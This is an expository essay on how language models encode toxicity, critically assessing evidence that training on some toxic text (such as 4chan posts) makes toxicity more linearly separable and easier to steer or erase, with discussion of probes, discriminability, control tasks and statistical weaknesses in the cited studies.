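# Linear Separability and Entanglement of Toxicity in Language Models

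## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Linear separability and entanglement describe how a language model encodes a concept in its internal states. A concept is more linearly separable the better a flat boundary through the space of those states divides examples with the concept from examples without it. It is more entangled when its encoding overlaps more with that of something else. Both ideas matter for toxicity (rude, hateful or threatening language, as human annotators or an automatic classifier score it) because of a puzzle about training data.

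A language model that has seen more toxic text in training may be easier to make non-toxic afterwards. Developers commonly filter such text out of the training corpus, reasonably expecting that a model trained to imitate text will imitate toxic text too. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of small models on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. Without any intervention, the models trained on more 4chan text mostly produced more toxic text. When the researchers intervened on the models' internal states, those trained with a moderate share of 4chan text were less toxic than the one trained with none.

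The proposed explanation is geometric. A model trained on data with little toxic text may store toxicity in directions that it shares with unrelated, more common concepts, so suppressing toxicity damages those concepts too. But the intervention could have worked for some other reason, and most of the difficulty is in distinguishing between the possible explanations.

Most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviewed 55 technical reports and found that developers used methods including lists of forbidden words, website blacklists and trained toxicity classifiers. It found no mention of such filtering for ten of the models in its taxonomy, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, so what their developers did is unclear.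 Recent disclosures are often brief. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the model's training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", but doesn't mention toxicity in that description. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of "not safe for work" material. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on how text about AI shapes the behaviour of models, cites the result from Li and colleagues as a challenge to the standard approach, but allows that some deployments may still need filtering.

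### Features as directions

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model. It adjusts the model's parameters to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over billions or trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to follow instructions or refuse some of them.

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. It also computes activations at the attention heads, the components within a layer that carry information between tokens. An activation may hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, and it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "is an insult" or "is in French". Much research starts from the hypothesis that a model encodes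 a feature along a direction in this space, so the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. The feature direction is the unit vector pointing that way, and the reading of the feature is the dot product of the activation and this vector.

In two dimensions, each sentence the model processes can be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper. Suppose toxicity increases from left to right, so that insults and threats fall mostly on the right and polite sentences mostly on the left. A linear probe is a classifier that uses labelled examples to fit a straight line between the two groups (in more dimensions, a flat surface) without changing the model. If few dots fall on the wrong side of the line, toxicity is highly separable.

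Now add two more features to the sheet, slang and French. Three directions cannot all stand at right angles to one another in two dimensions, so some of them have to overlap. This is superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. The most even arrangement places slang at 60 degrees from the toxicity direction and French at 120, which puts the three lines 60 degrees apart. The entanglement of a feature is the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's direction. Li and colleagues write it, for a feature *i* with unit direction *v*ᵢ, as

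*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*.

The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so every feature on this sheet has an entanglement of 0.5. A feature at right angles to all the others would have an entanglement of 0, and one that points in the same direction as another, or in exactly the opposite direction, would have an entanglement of 1. The formula takes the absolute value because opposite features are also dependent. For example, a model that represents "polite" as the exact reverse of "toxic" cannot change one without changing the other.

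Li and colleagues contrast the even layout with one in which a single feature is far from the other two, which are close together. If toxicity stays where it is on the sheet while slang moves to 80 degrees and French to 100, the entanglement of toxicity drops to about 0.17. That of slang and French rises to 0.94 because they are now only 20 degrees apart.

The difference matters when someone edits the activations. Steering adds a vector to them while the model generates text, to shift its behaviour. Moving every dot four units to the left makes the output politer. In the even layout, this also lowers the slang reading by two units and raises the French reading by two, so a user who wanted less abuse also gets stiffer prose that drifts into French. When toxicity stands apart, the same move changes each of the other readings by only about 0.7 units. This unwanted change is called interference,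 and its size is the length of the added vector multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

Concept erasure is more drastic. It edits activations so that a class of predictors, usually linear ones, can no longer recover the concept. The simplest way to do this on the sheet is to flatten every dot onto a vertical line, which discards its left-right position. If the two crowds differed only from left to right, no straight cut can now separate them. But flattening also discards any part of the other features that lay along the same axis. A purely slang activation loses a quarter of its slang reading in the even layout and about 3 percent in the other. Erasure attracts interest partly because gentler methods are shallow. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) points to probing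 evidence that harmful directions survive earlier attempts at detoxification.

Unlike with the sheet, nobody has a complete list of a real model's features, or even a good estimate of how many there are, so nobody can check them all to find the one that overlaps most with toxicity. Measuring probe accuracy takes only some labelled sentences and a little computing time, so it is tempting to use accuracy as a stand-in for that overlap.

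### Where the question came from

The puzzle began in research on training data. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each to test how common choices about the corpus affect a model. In the toxicity experiments, they scored documents with Perspective API, a classifier that rates how likely a text is to be toxic from 0 to 1, and removed every document above a threshold. They also did the reverse, removing the documents with the lowest scores, which left a corpus with a higher proportion of toxic text.

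They then measured toxic generation, a model's tendency to continue a prompt with toxic text, and toxicity identification, its ability to recognise such text. They tested identification after fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples. The results below are for C4, a cleaned scrape of the web, and show the percentage change from the model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

| Filter | Corpus kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
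|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop scores below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Drop scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Drop scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Drop scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Drop scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Filtering lowered both the production of toxic text and the ability to recognise it, but it lowered production much more. The filter at 0.5 cut toxic generation by about a third and identification by less than 2 percent. Only the strictest setting seriously reduced identification, and most of that loss was on DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult hate-speech examples. The score on DynaHate's fourth round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Even at this setting, the models kept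 much of their ability to recognise toxicity.

Longpre and colleagues grant that the loss in question answering might come from having less text to train on. That explanation fits identification less well, because the inverse filter also shrank the corpus and yet produced the best identification score on every dataset. Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. Pretraining was too expensive for the researchers to repeat, so differences of a point or so deserve little weight. They also used Perspective API both to choose which documents to drop and to decide which generations counted as toxic. Li and colleagues used it to score their models' output as well. The service closes after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so anyone repeating either study after that will need another scorer.

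Longpre and colleagues argued from this trade-off that pretraining should favour the ability to recognise toxicity, since developers can curb toxic output afterwards. They did not examine how the models represented toxicity. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so a score measured afterwards reflects both what the model could learn from fine-tuning and what it had already encoded.

Li and colleagues took up this question partly because Lee and colleagues (2024) had found that a standard method of alignment training leaves the mechanisms that produce toxic text in place and teaches the model to bypass them. If post-training cannot remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, perhaps developers should strengthen that knowledge and use it to control the model's output. In models of about one billion parameters, linear probes for toxicity were more accurate on average when the training corpus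 included 4chan. In a separate toy model, small enough for the researchers to know every feature, features became less entangled as they became more common.

These are different measurements on different systems. The paper's abstract says the larger models have "a less entangled linear representation" of toxicity, but the measurements on those models were of probe accuracy. Inferring less entanglement from probe accuracy needs separate support.

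### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case that toxic training text makes a model cheaper to detoxify runs like this:

1. More exposure to toxic text in pretraining makes toxicity more linearly separable in the model's activations.
2. It does so because rare features share directions with common ones, and a feature that becomes more frequent gets a direction more its own.
3. Higher separability therefore indicates lower entanglement.
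4. Lower entanglement makes steering and erasure cheaper in side effects.

Premise 1 is the easiest to check because it requires only probes and models trained on different corpora. It is less clear how far the premise extends beyond toxicity. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of pretraining, token by token, and found that the resulting models were no harder to train to refuse medical questions. They do not think this contradicts the work on toxicity. A model without medical training can refuse by distinguishing unfamiliar words from familiar ones, whereas polite training text contains nearly all the words used in insults, just not used that way.

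The causal claim in premise 2 has alternatives. More examples of toxic text might teach a model more precisely what counts as toxic, for example that a sentence without swear words can be a threat. This could improve a probe's accuracy without changing the angle between any two feature directions. Favouring superposition over this simpler explanation would require evidence about the directions themselves.

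The sheet of paper also shows that premise 3 is not true by definition. If the toxic crowd moves further to the right while the lines for slang and French stay where they were, fewer dots fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Separability goes up, but the entanglement of toxicity does not change. The inference works only if exposure changes real models mainly by rotating directions apart, and less by moving the crowds apart.

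Premise 4 is close to a theorem on the sheet, where interference is a push times a cosine. In a language model, a change to the activations at one layer passes through all the later layers before it affects a word of output. Researchers therefore measure the damage at the output, usually as cross-entropy loss, the model's average error in predicting ordinary text. An intervention that makes a model polite but raises this loss a great deal has also reduced the model's general ability.

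The practical advice could be sound even if the explanation is wrong. If models trained on more toxic text respond better to steering for reasons unrelated to entanglement, a developer still has grounds to leave some of that text in the training data. But the developer could no longer take high probe accuracy as a sign that a given model can be steered with little damage to its other abilities, or expect that whatever helped with steering will also help with erasure.

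## What a linear probe for toxicity measures

The argument for keeping toxic text in the training data starts from the accuracy of a linear probe. Researchers usually fit it by logistic regression, which finds a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* from the activations *x* of the labelled sentences. The probe's estimate of the probability that a sentence is toxic is

*P*(toxic | *x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *x* + *b*))).

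The probe labels a sentence toxic when *w* · *x* + *b* is positive, so the boundary is the flat surface where that sum is zero. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct labels on sentences not used to fit the probe.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, fitted a probe of this kind to GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019 whose activations contain 1,024 numbers. They took 561,808 online comments from the Jigsaw toxic comment dataset and averaged the last layer's activations over all the tokens of each comment. They fitted the probe on 90 percent of the comments, and it labelled 94 percent of the rest correctly. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, used the same method on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models, and accuracy was above 91 percent on each.

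Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of labels. If nine comments in ten are harmless, a probe that labels every comment harmless is 90 percent accurate. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) instead reports the AUC of its probes, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever the mix of labels.

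### Accuracy, margin and spread

Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each sentence falls. The margin of a sentence is its distance from the boundary, counted as positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong one. A third quantity, the discriminability index *d*′, compares the gap between the two groups with the spread within them. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) computes it along the line through the two group means, as

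*d*′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²)),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the two groups on that line and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances.

The table describes three hypothetical models, each tested on three toxic sentences and three polite ones. It gives the distance of each toxic sentence from the boundary, and the polite sentences are at the same distances on the other side. The last column shows the expected accuracy after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to every distance.

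| Model | Toxic sentences | Accuracy | Smallest margin | *d*′ | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 100% | 1 | 4.9 | 82% |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 100% | 4 | 12.2 | 99% |
| C | 4, 8, 12 | 100% | 4 | 4.9 | 99% |

The probe has perfect accuracy on all three models, but a little noise makes it unreliable on model A. Model C is model A with every activation multiplied by four. It looks as robust as model B only because the noise is small compared with its activations. If the noise also grew fourfold, accuracy on model C would fall to 82 percent, as it does on model A. Models A and C have the same *d*′ because scale doesn't affect it. Comparing margins between models, or between layers of one model, requires first putting the activations on a common scale.

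Accuracy also becomes less informative as it rises. If the two groups are equally large and follow normal distributions with the same spread, the best possible accuracy is Φ(*d*′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A *d*′ of 3.1 then gives 94 percent, a *d*′ of 6 gives 99.87 percent and a *d*′ of 8 gives 99.997 percent. On a thousand test sentences, raising *d*′ from 6 to 8 reduces the errors from about one to none. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly prefers *d*′ to measures of overlap because *d*′ still reflects the distance between groups that no longer overlap.

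### What can inflate accuracy

A probe can use any property that tends to accompany the toxic label in its data. The most obvious is vocabulary. Yang and colleagues looked up which tokens their four probe vectors pointed towards most strongly, and found mostly swear words and insults.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced the score of a toxicity probe back through Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They replaced part of each layer with a transcoder, a substitute network that breaks the layer's computation into more interpretable features. A small set of features explained a substantial part of the probe's score, and two from the first layer carried most of that signal. One responded to language that belittles a person's intelligence or sanity, the other to strong expletives and slurs. Palit and colleagues had chosen paired sentences to keep the probe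 from relying on keywords, but pairing evidently doesn't guarantee this. Their method can't detect features that the transcoder leaves out, which may include subtler signals.

Mentions of identity groups cause another problem. Because online hate often targets minorities, comments that mention Muslims or disabled people are more likely to be toxic in many datasets than comments that don't. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) note in *ToxiGen* that detection systems therefore flag harmless mentions of such groups. A probe fitted to this kind of data can rely on these mentions too. Held-out accuracy won't reveal this, because the held-out comments come from the same source and contain the same correlation.

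Genre can have a similar effect. If the toxic examples come from a forum and the harmless ones from an encyclopedia, a probe may be able to tell them apart by slang and spelling mistakes alone. Palit and colleagues found a mild case of this in their probe for sentiment in film reviews. Its most informative feature was present in 87 of 100 cases and responded almost equally to positive and negative reviews, so it probably detects genre rather than sentiment.

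These shortcuts don't necessarily cancel out when researchers test two models on the same sentences. A model trained on a lot of 4chan text may represent slurs and forum slang more distinctly than one trained on none. A probe on the first model could then score higher even if the model were no better at recognising hostility in ordinary words.

### Control tasks and held-out words

The best-known check on probes is the control task from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019). They gave each distinct word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model can't have encoded these random labels, so any success comes from the probe's own capacity to memorise. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

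Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were substantially more selective, so the layer that looked best could depend on which measure was used. Linear probes were also more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to keep a toxicity probe linear.

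*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike real language. The task gives "love" one fixed label, even though the word can be a noun or a verb in English. The ideal solution is therefore a lookup table that returns the most frequent label for any word it doesn't contain.

A more basic difficulty is that the control task doesn't suit toxicity data. It works when the same words occur in the training and test data, so that a probe can do well by memorising their labels, but whole comments rarely recur. If researchers gave each comment a random label, any probe would get about 50 percent on held-out comments, and selectivity would just be accuracy on the real labels minus 50. A probe that only detected swear words would have high selectivity, because it would fail on the random labels and do well on the real ones. In the case of toxicity,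 high selectivity is therefore weaker evidence than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests when it takes high selectivity as a sign that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property".

A useful control has to test for the shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example from a different field. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers insert them into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A toxicity study could likewise shuffle its labels among sentences that mention the same group or come from the same forum. A probe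 that detects only the group or forum would then do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

Researchers can check whether the probe relies on particular words by training it on sentences with one set of toxic words and testing it on sentences with another. They also need a baseline, usually a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a sentence but ignores their order. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, ran this sort of test for moral language on OLMo-2 1B, an open model with published training checkpoints. In each of 200 sentence pairs, a mild word changed the moral meaning. For example, a woman lies to her parents "to protect" her brother in one sentence and "to humiliate" him in the other.

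The pairs followed four constructions, which shared almost none of the words that distinguished the two sentences in a pair. Probes trained on three constructions reached 84.8 percent on the fourth, compared with 59.8 percent for a bag-of-words classifier, so the probes must have been using information about context. In a simpler set of pairs, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", single words were enough to reach 86 percent. A high probe score on the simpler set is therefore much weaker evidence that the model encodes anything beyond vocabulary.

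Deliberately misleading wording is a harsher test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to identify which capabilities a user's request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was fully correct 94 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a bag-of-words classifier. On 220 requests written to mislead, the figures dropped to 60 and 39 percent. The probe still outperformed the classifier, but much of its accuracy depended on requests being worded in the usual way.

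The most important check on a toxicity probe is the held-out-word test with a word baseline, followed by a control for identity groups and source. A probe is less likely to memorise its examples when there are many of them. Lee and colleagues fitted about a thousand weights to roughly half a million comments, far too many to memorise. Wehner and Fritz used only 500 examples per probe, so the held-out test matters more for their probes.

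### The hard case of implicit hate

"You're a complete idiot" is easy for a probe to classify as toxic because it contains the word "idiot." "I always count the spoons after one of them has been to dinner" contains no rude word, so a reader has to infer that the speaker is accusing "them" of theft.

Hartvigsen and colleagues built *ToxiGen* around statements of this second kind. It contains more than 274,000 machine-generated sentences about 13 minority groups, with as many harmless as toxic sentences for each group, so a probe can't predict the label from the group mentioned. For some of the sentences, the researchers used a toxicity classifier to steer generation towards text that the classifier got wrong. Annotators thought humans had written 90.5 percent of the machine-generated examples they saw.

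Linear probes can sometimes compete with fine-tuned models at detecting implicit hate speech. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) tested NV-Embed, a language model adapted to turn whole texts into vectors, and measured F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. On ToxiGen, a linear probe on NV-Embed scored about three points higher than E5, a different embedding model, after full fine-tuning. The probe scored only two points lower than a fine-tuned version of NV-Embed. On DynaHate and another collection of offensive posts, however, the fine-tuned E5 did better than the probe.

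So a good deal of implicit hate can be linearly separable, at least in a strong embedding model. But the same system generated the training and test sentences, so some of the score may come from regularities in its style. Results for a probe on ToxiGen would be more convincing if the probe were trained on human-written text or tested on groups absent from its training data.

### When accuracy stops changing

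Once a probe classifies nearly every sentence correctly, its accuracy can't show whether the encoding is still changing. Reblitz-Richardson probed the simpler moral pairs at 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, covering the first 36,000 steps of pretraining. Mean accuracy across the 16 layers reached about 95 percent by step 4,000 and then stayed flat.

Reblitz-Richardson also added increasing amounts of random noise to the activations and recorded the noise level at which accuracy fell below 60 percent. She calls an encoding fragile if this level is low. The level kept changing long after accuracy had plateaued. Its average across layers fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000.

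The encoding appears to become much more fragile while accuracy stays the same, mostly because of the scale of the activations, which also causes the difference between models A and C in the table above. A fixed amount of noise does more harm where activations are small, and in OLMo-2 1B they are about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones. Reblitz-Richardson corrected for this by rescaling every layer's activations to a common size and retraining the probes. Tolerance was then nearly constant, at 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. Before the correction, late layers tolerated 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones; afterwards, they tolerated about twice as much. On these pairs, the strength of the encoding therefore seems to have changed little after accuracy levelled off.

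A fine-tuning experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that models can differ even when probe accuracy is nearly the same. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint on three corpora: fables and fairy tales, repetitive moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and non-moral text by Darwin. The best layer's accuracy ended at 74, 75 and 75 percent, respectively. The average noise tolerance was 7.38 for the tales, 5.63 for the moral statements and 6.94 for Darwin.

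Scale affected this comparison too, since the model trained on moral statements had activations about 10 percent smaller. After a correction for scale and a more exact estimate of tolerance, that model was still the most fragile, with a tolerance of 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. But the correction removed about two thirds of the gap, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference from the fairy-tale model barely excludes zero, running from 0.01 to 0.91. The effect is probably real but small.

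Two models trained on different amounts of toxic text could likewise have the same probe accuracy but differ in how robustly they encode toxicity. More text on a topic doesn't necessarily make the encoding more robust. The corpus with the most explicit moral statements produced the most fragile encoding, perhaps because, as Reblitz-Richardson suggests, the model memorised the templates.

### One direction or several

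So far, the probe's weight vector has been treated as the single direction of toxicity. Lee and colleagues used it that way to search GPT-2 Medium for the parameters that produce toxic text. Each layer's feed-forward block adds a weighted sum of 4,096 fixed value vectors to the activation, with weights that depend on the context. Lee and colleagues took the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe and checked which words each one made more likely. Some promoted swear words, others words like "delusional" and "hypocritical", and others sexual terms.

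Subtracting the probe vector from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.245, so the probe direction influences the output as well as predicting the label. The subtraction also raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 21.7 to 23.6.

Lee and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. With 24,576 pairs of polite and toxic continuations available, DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. The toxic value vectors hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 before and after training, but the model gave them less weight. Yang and colleagues reproduced only this reduction in weight, for the 256 most toxic vectors in each of their four models, and obtained 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's effect.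 The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the feed-forward blocks.

*GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that toxicity occupies a subspace spanned by several directions. *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (Wang, Sudhakar and Ji, 2021) had proposed the same for BERT. Duan and colleagues compared activations on toxic and non-toxic sentence pairs at each layer, extracted the main directions of difference, and kept those most strongly associated with toxic words. The resulting subspace had 4 dimensions in GPT-2 Medium, 5 in GPT-J 6B, 21 in OPT 6.7B and 45 in Mistral 7B. Even the largest covers only about 1 percent of the available dimensions.

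*Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, reports that switching off the 500 most toxic value vectors lowered toxicity scores by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. It concludes that the remaining vectors can combine to produce toxic text, so a whole subspace has to be removed. The experiment is evidence against a small set of toxic vectors, but it doesn't establish that removing a subspace is necessary, because thousands of vectors can also combine along a single direction.

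The directions themselves provide better but mixed evidence. In the 2025 version, the five most toxic directions in GPT-2 Medium, which came from different layers, had cosine similarities close to 1, so they were practically the same direction. In the revised version, which covers more layers, some directions nearly coincide while others, also toxic, are clearly different. The number of dimensions also depends on thresholds the researchers chose. Both versions ranked directions by their association with a list of bad words, so a direction for implicit hate would have had little chance of being selected. Wang and colleagues' method has a similar bias because it compares each toxic sentence with a copy that masks the offending words.

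Wehner and Fritz report that toxicity probes trained on separate samples had weight vectors with low cosine similarity, although all the probes read the same layer of the same model. This fits the subspace view, but it could also happen with a single toxicity direction. With few examples and many dimensions, quite different vectors can separate toxic from non-toxic text about equally well.

Even with unlimited data, the best probe can point away from the feature direction. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weight vector is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are now the mean activations of the two groups. Suppose toxicity shifts activations only along the first of two axes, while slang makes both coordinates vary together, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. The best weight vector is proportional to (1, −0.8), which is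 39 degrees from the toxicity direction. Subtracting some of the second coordinate cancels part of the variation that slang causes in the first.

A probe can also be accurate without detecting everything that people call toxic. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes an attempt to find a single toxicity direction using ToxiGen. Removing one candidate direction from the activations made the output unintelligible. After another was removed, the model stopped refusing outright but still didn't produce toxic text. The attempt was brief and reported in an appendix, and a better method might have succeeded. The result is consistent with a warning in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) that directions found by probing may predict toxicity without causing it.

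If the subspace view is right, a single accuracy figure may not show which kinds of toxicity a probe detects or how much their directions overlap with other features. Suppose a model encodes explicit insults and implicit hate along separate directions, and the test set has 1,000 harmless sentences, 900 insults and 100 examples of implicit hate. A probe that misses all the implicit hate but classifies everything else correctly is 95 percent accurate. A probe on a second model that also detects the implicit hate is 100 percent accurate, even if both models encode insults identically. The improvement would come from a direction that the first probe missed, and the direction for insults could overlap with other features as much as before.

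## Probing results from models trained with and without toxic text

The main evidence that toxic training text makes toxicity more separable comes from two of the models Li and colleagues trained. They probed each attention head separately, so each model's result is a distribution of several hundred accuracies.

### Twelve models and two corpora

Li and colleagues trained from scratch on Olmo-1B, an open model design from the Allen Institute for AI, using C4 as the clean text and 4chan as the toxic text. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so that no model would do worse from having less clean text, and added 4chan text in steps of five percentage points, from 0 to 25 percent. The corpus grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens as a result. They trained on each of the six mixtures twice with different random seeds, and each run took less than 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. They don't recommend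 25 percent, which they call "overly exaggerated", but went that high to be sure of passing the most useful share.

Some details of this description are inconsistent. The totals imply that the largest corpus contains 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan text, which is 22 percent of that corpus, or 28 percent of the amount of C4, but not 25 percent of either. Li and colleagues also give the model 24 layers of 16 heads and activations of 1,024 numbers, whereas AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B* lists 16 layers of 16 heads and activations of 2,048 numbers. A table in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) lists an OLMo model with 16 layers of width 1,024 at 371 million parameters, and eight more such layers would bring the total to only about 500 million. Either the description contains a mistake or the models were about half the stated size. This hardly affects the argument, but it means that each model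 had either 384 or 256 probes.

The 4chan text is also less uniformly toxic than Li and colleagues assume when they treat almost all of it as toxic. It comes from a dataset described in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, for which Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) collected 134.5 million posts from the forum's Politically Incorrect board between June 2016 and November 2019. They scored the posts with Perspective API, and only 37 percent scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Perspective probably misses some of the board's coded slang, so the true share may be higher. If the 37 percent figure is right, though, the "25 percent toxic" corpus was only about 8 or 9 percent toxic.

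### A probe for every head

Li and colleagues built the probes using 8,960 ToxiGen sentences that human annotators had rated. They ran each sentence through the model and recorded every attention head's activation at the last token, the only position where a head can draw on the whole sentence. They then used a random 80% of the sentences, about 7,170, to fit a linear classifier for each head, and measured each classifier's accuracy on the rest. A head's activation contains 64 or 128 numbers, depending on which description of the model is right, so each probe had far more training examples than weights and was unlikely to overfit.

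*ToxiGen* suits this comparison because just over 98 percent of its sentences contain no profanity or slurs, so a model can't gain much on this test just by learning more swear words from 4chan. But its labels are less clear-cut. In a sample of 792 sentences, each labelled by three annotators, all three agreed on 55 percent and at least two agreed on 93 percent. Even an excellent probe will therefore disagree with some debatable labels. The annotators found 30 percent of that sample harmful. If the 8,960 sentences have a similar balance, a probe that labelled everything harmless would be about 70 percent accurate. Li and colleagues don't give the balance, so it is hard to judge how well even the best heads did.

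They compared the model trained on C4 alone with the model trained on a mix with 25 percent 4chan data. The average head was more accurate in the second model, with a p-value of 0.0002 and a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 for the difference. They give no unit, but the interval must be in percentage points because two accuracies written as fractions can't differ by more than 1. The average improvement was therefore about 0.9 points. For comparison, if a head is 75 percent accurate, the sampling error on 1,790 sentences is about one point.

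The p-value and the interval are inconsistent if they come from an ordinary test over hundreds of heads, because an interval so narrow and so far from zero would imply a p-value of around one in a trillion. Li and colleagues don't name their test, but they may have used a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "clean" and "4chan" many times and counts how often the shuffled labels produce as large a gap. With 5,000 arrangements, the smallest p-value such a test can give is 0.0002.

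A bigger problem is that a test over heads treats each head as independent evidence, when the fair unit of comparison is the training run. All the heads in a network come from the same training run, and later heads use what earlier ones have computed, so if one early head detects hostility well, many later heads will too. Two models trained on identical data with different seeds would also differ somewhat in average accuracy, and an interval computed over heads doesn't include that variation.

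Li and colleagues trained each mixture twice but present the probe results as a comparison of two models. If they had probed both runs of each mixture and both 4chan runs had scored higher than both clean runs, chance alone would produce that outcome one time in six. With five runs of each mixture, the chance of every 4chan run scoring higher than every clean run would be 1 in 252, so that result would be convincing even if the average gap were only a point.

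### Why the best heads matter most

Li and colleagues emphasize the shape of the distribution more than its average. The 4chan model had more heads with highly accurate probes, which they call a "fatter" right tail. This matters for their later steering method, inference-time intervention, which adds a vector only at the heads with the most accurate probes to limit damage to the model's other abilities. They used 30 heads, so a better encoding of toxicity in the remaining heads would not help.

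The average can't show which heads improved. If all 384 heads gained 0.9 points, the best 30 would be only 0.9 points better. If the best 30 accounted for the entire gain, each would be about 11.5 points better, and the average would be the same. In the second case, inference-time intervention could use heads with much higher probe accuracy.

The evidence is weaker for the tail than for the average. Li and colleagues show the tail in plots of the two distributions, but they don't count the heads above some threshold or test the difference. Luck also has the most influence on the highest of a few hundred noisy scores, since some heads score that high because the test sentences happened to suit them. It would be better to pick the 30 best heads in each model, test them on new sentences and compare the two averages. This would also need several training runs, for the same reason as before.

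### Words near the probe direction

Li and colleagues also compared probes' weight vectors with the model's vocabulary. They trained new probes on the Jigsaw comments, this time using the residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads and adds to. The model has an output vector for each token, which it uses to score that token as a candidate for the next word. For the layer where the probe was most accurate in each model, they listed the 50 tokens whose output vectors were closest to the probe's weight vector. By their count, about 6 of the 50 were toxic in the clean model and about 11 in the 4chan model.

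The clean model's list includes "fool" and "hate", and the 4chan model's includes "stupid", "worst" and "mock". But most tokens on both lists are fragments or have no obvious connection with toxicity, such as "gnu" and "WorldCat" on the first and "helm" and "corrected" on the second. The probes Yang and colleagues examined pointed mostly towards swear words and insults. By comparison, neither direction here looks like an especially clean encoding of toxicity.

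Li and colleagues don't mark which tokens they counted, and some are debatable. "Gay" on the first list and "Jew" and "Jews" on the second are names for groups of people, not insults in themselves. Even if the count is right, 6 against 11 out of 50 is weak evidence. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.29, so a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in ten. A stronger experiment would take several hundred tokens from each of several runs and have people rate them without knowing which model they came from.

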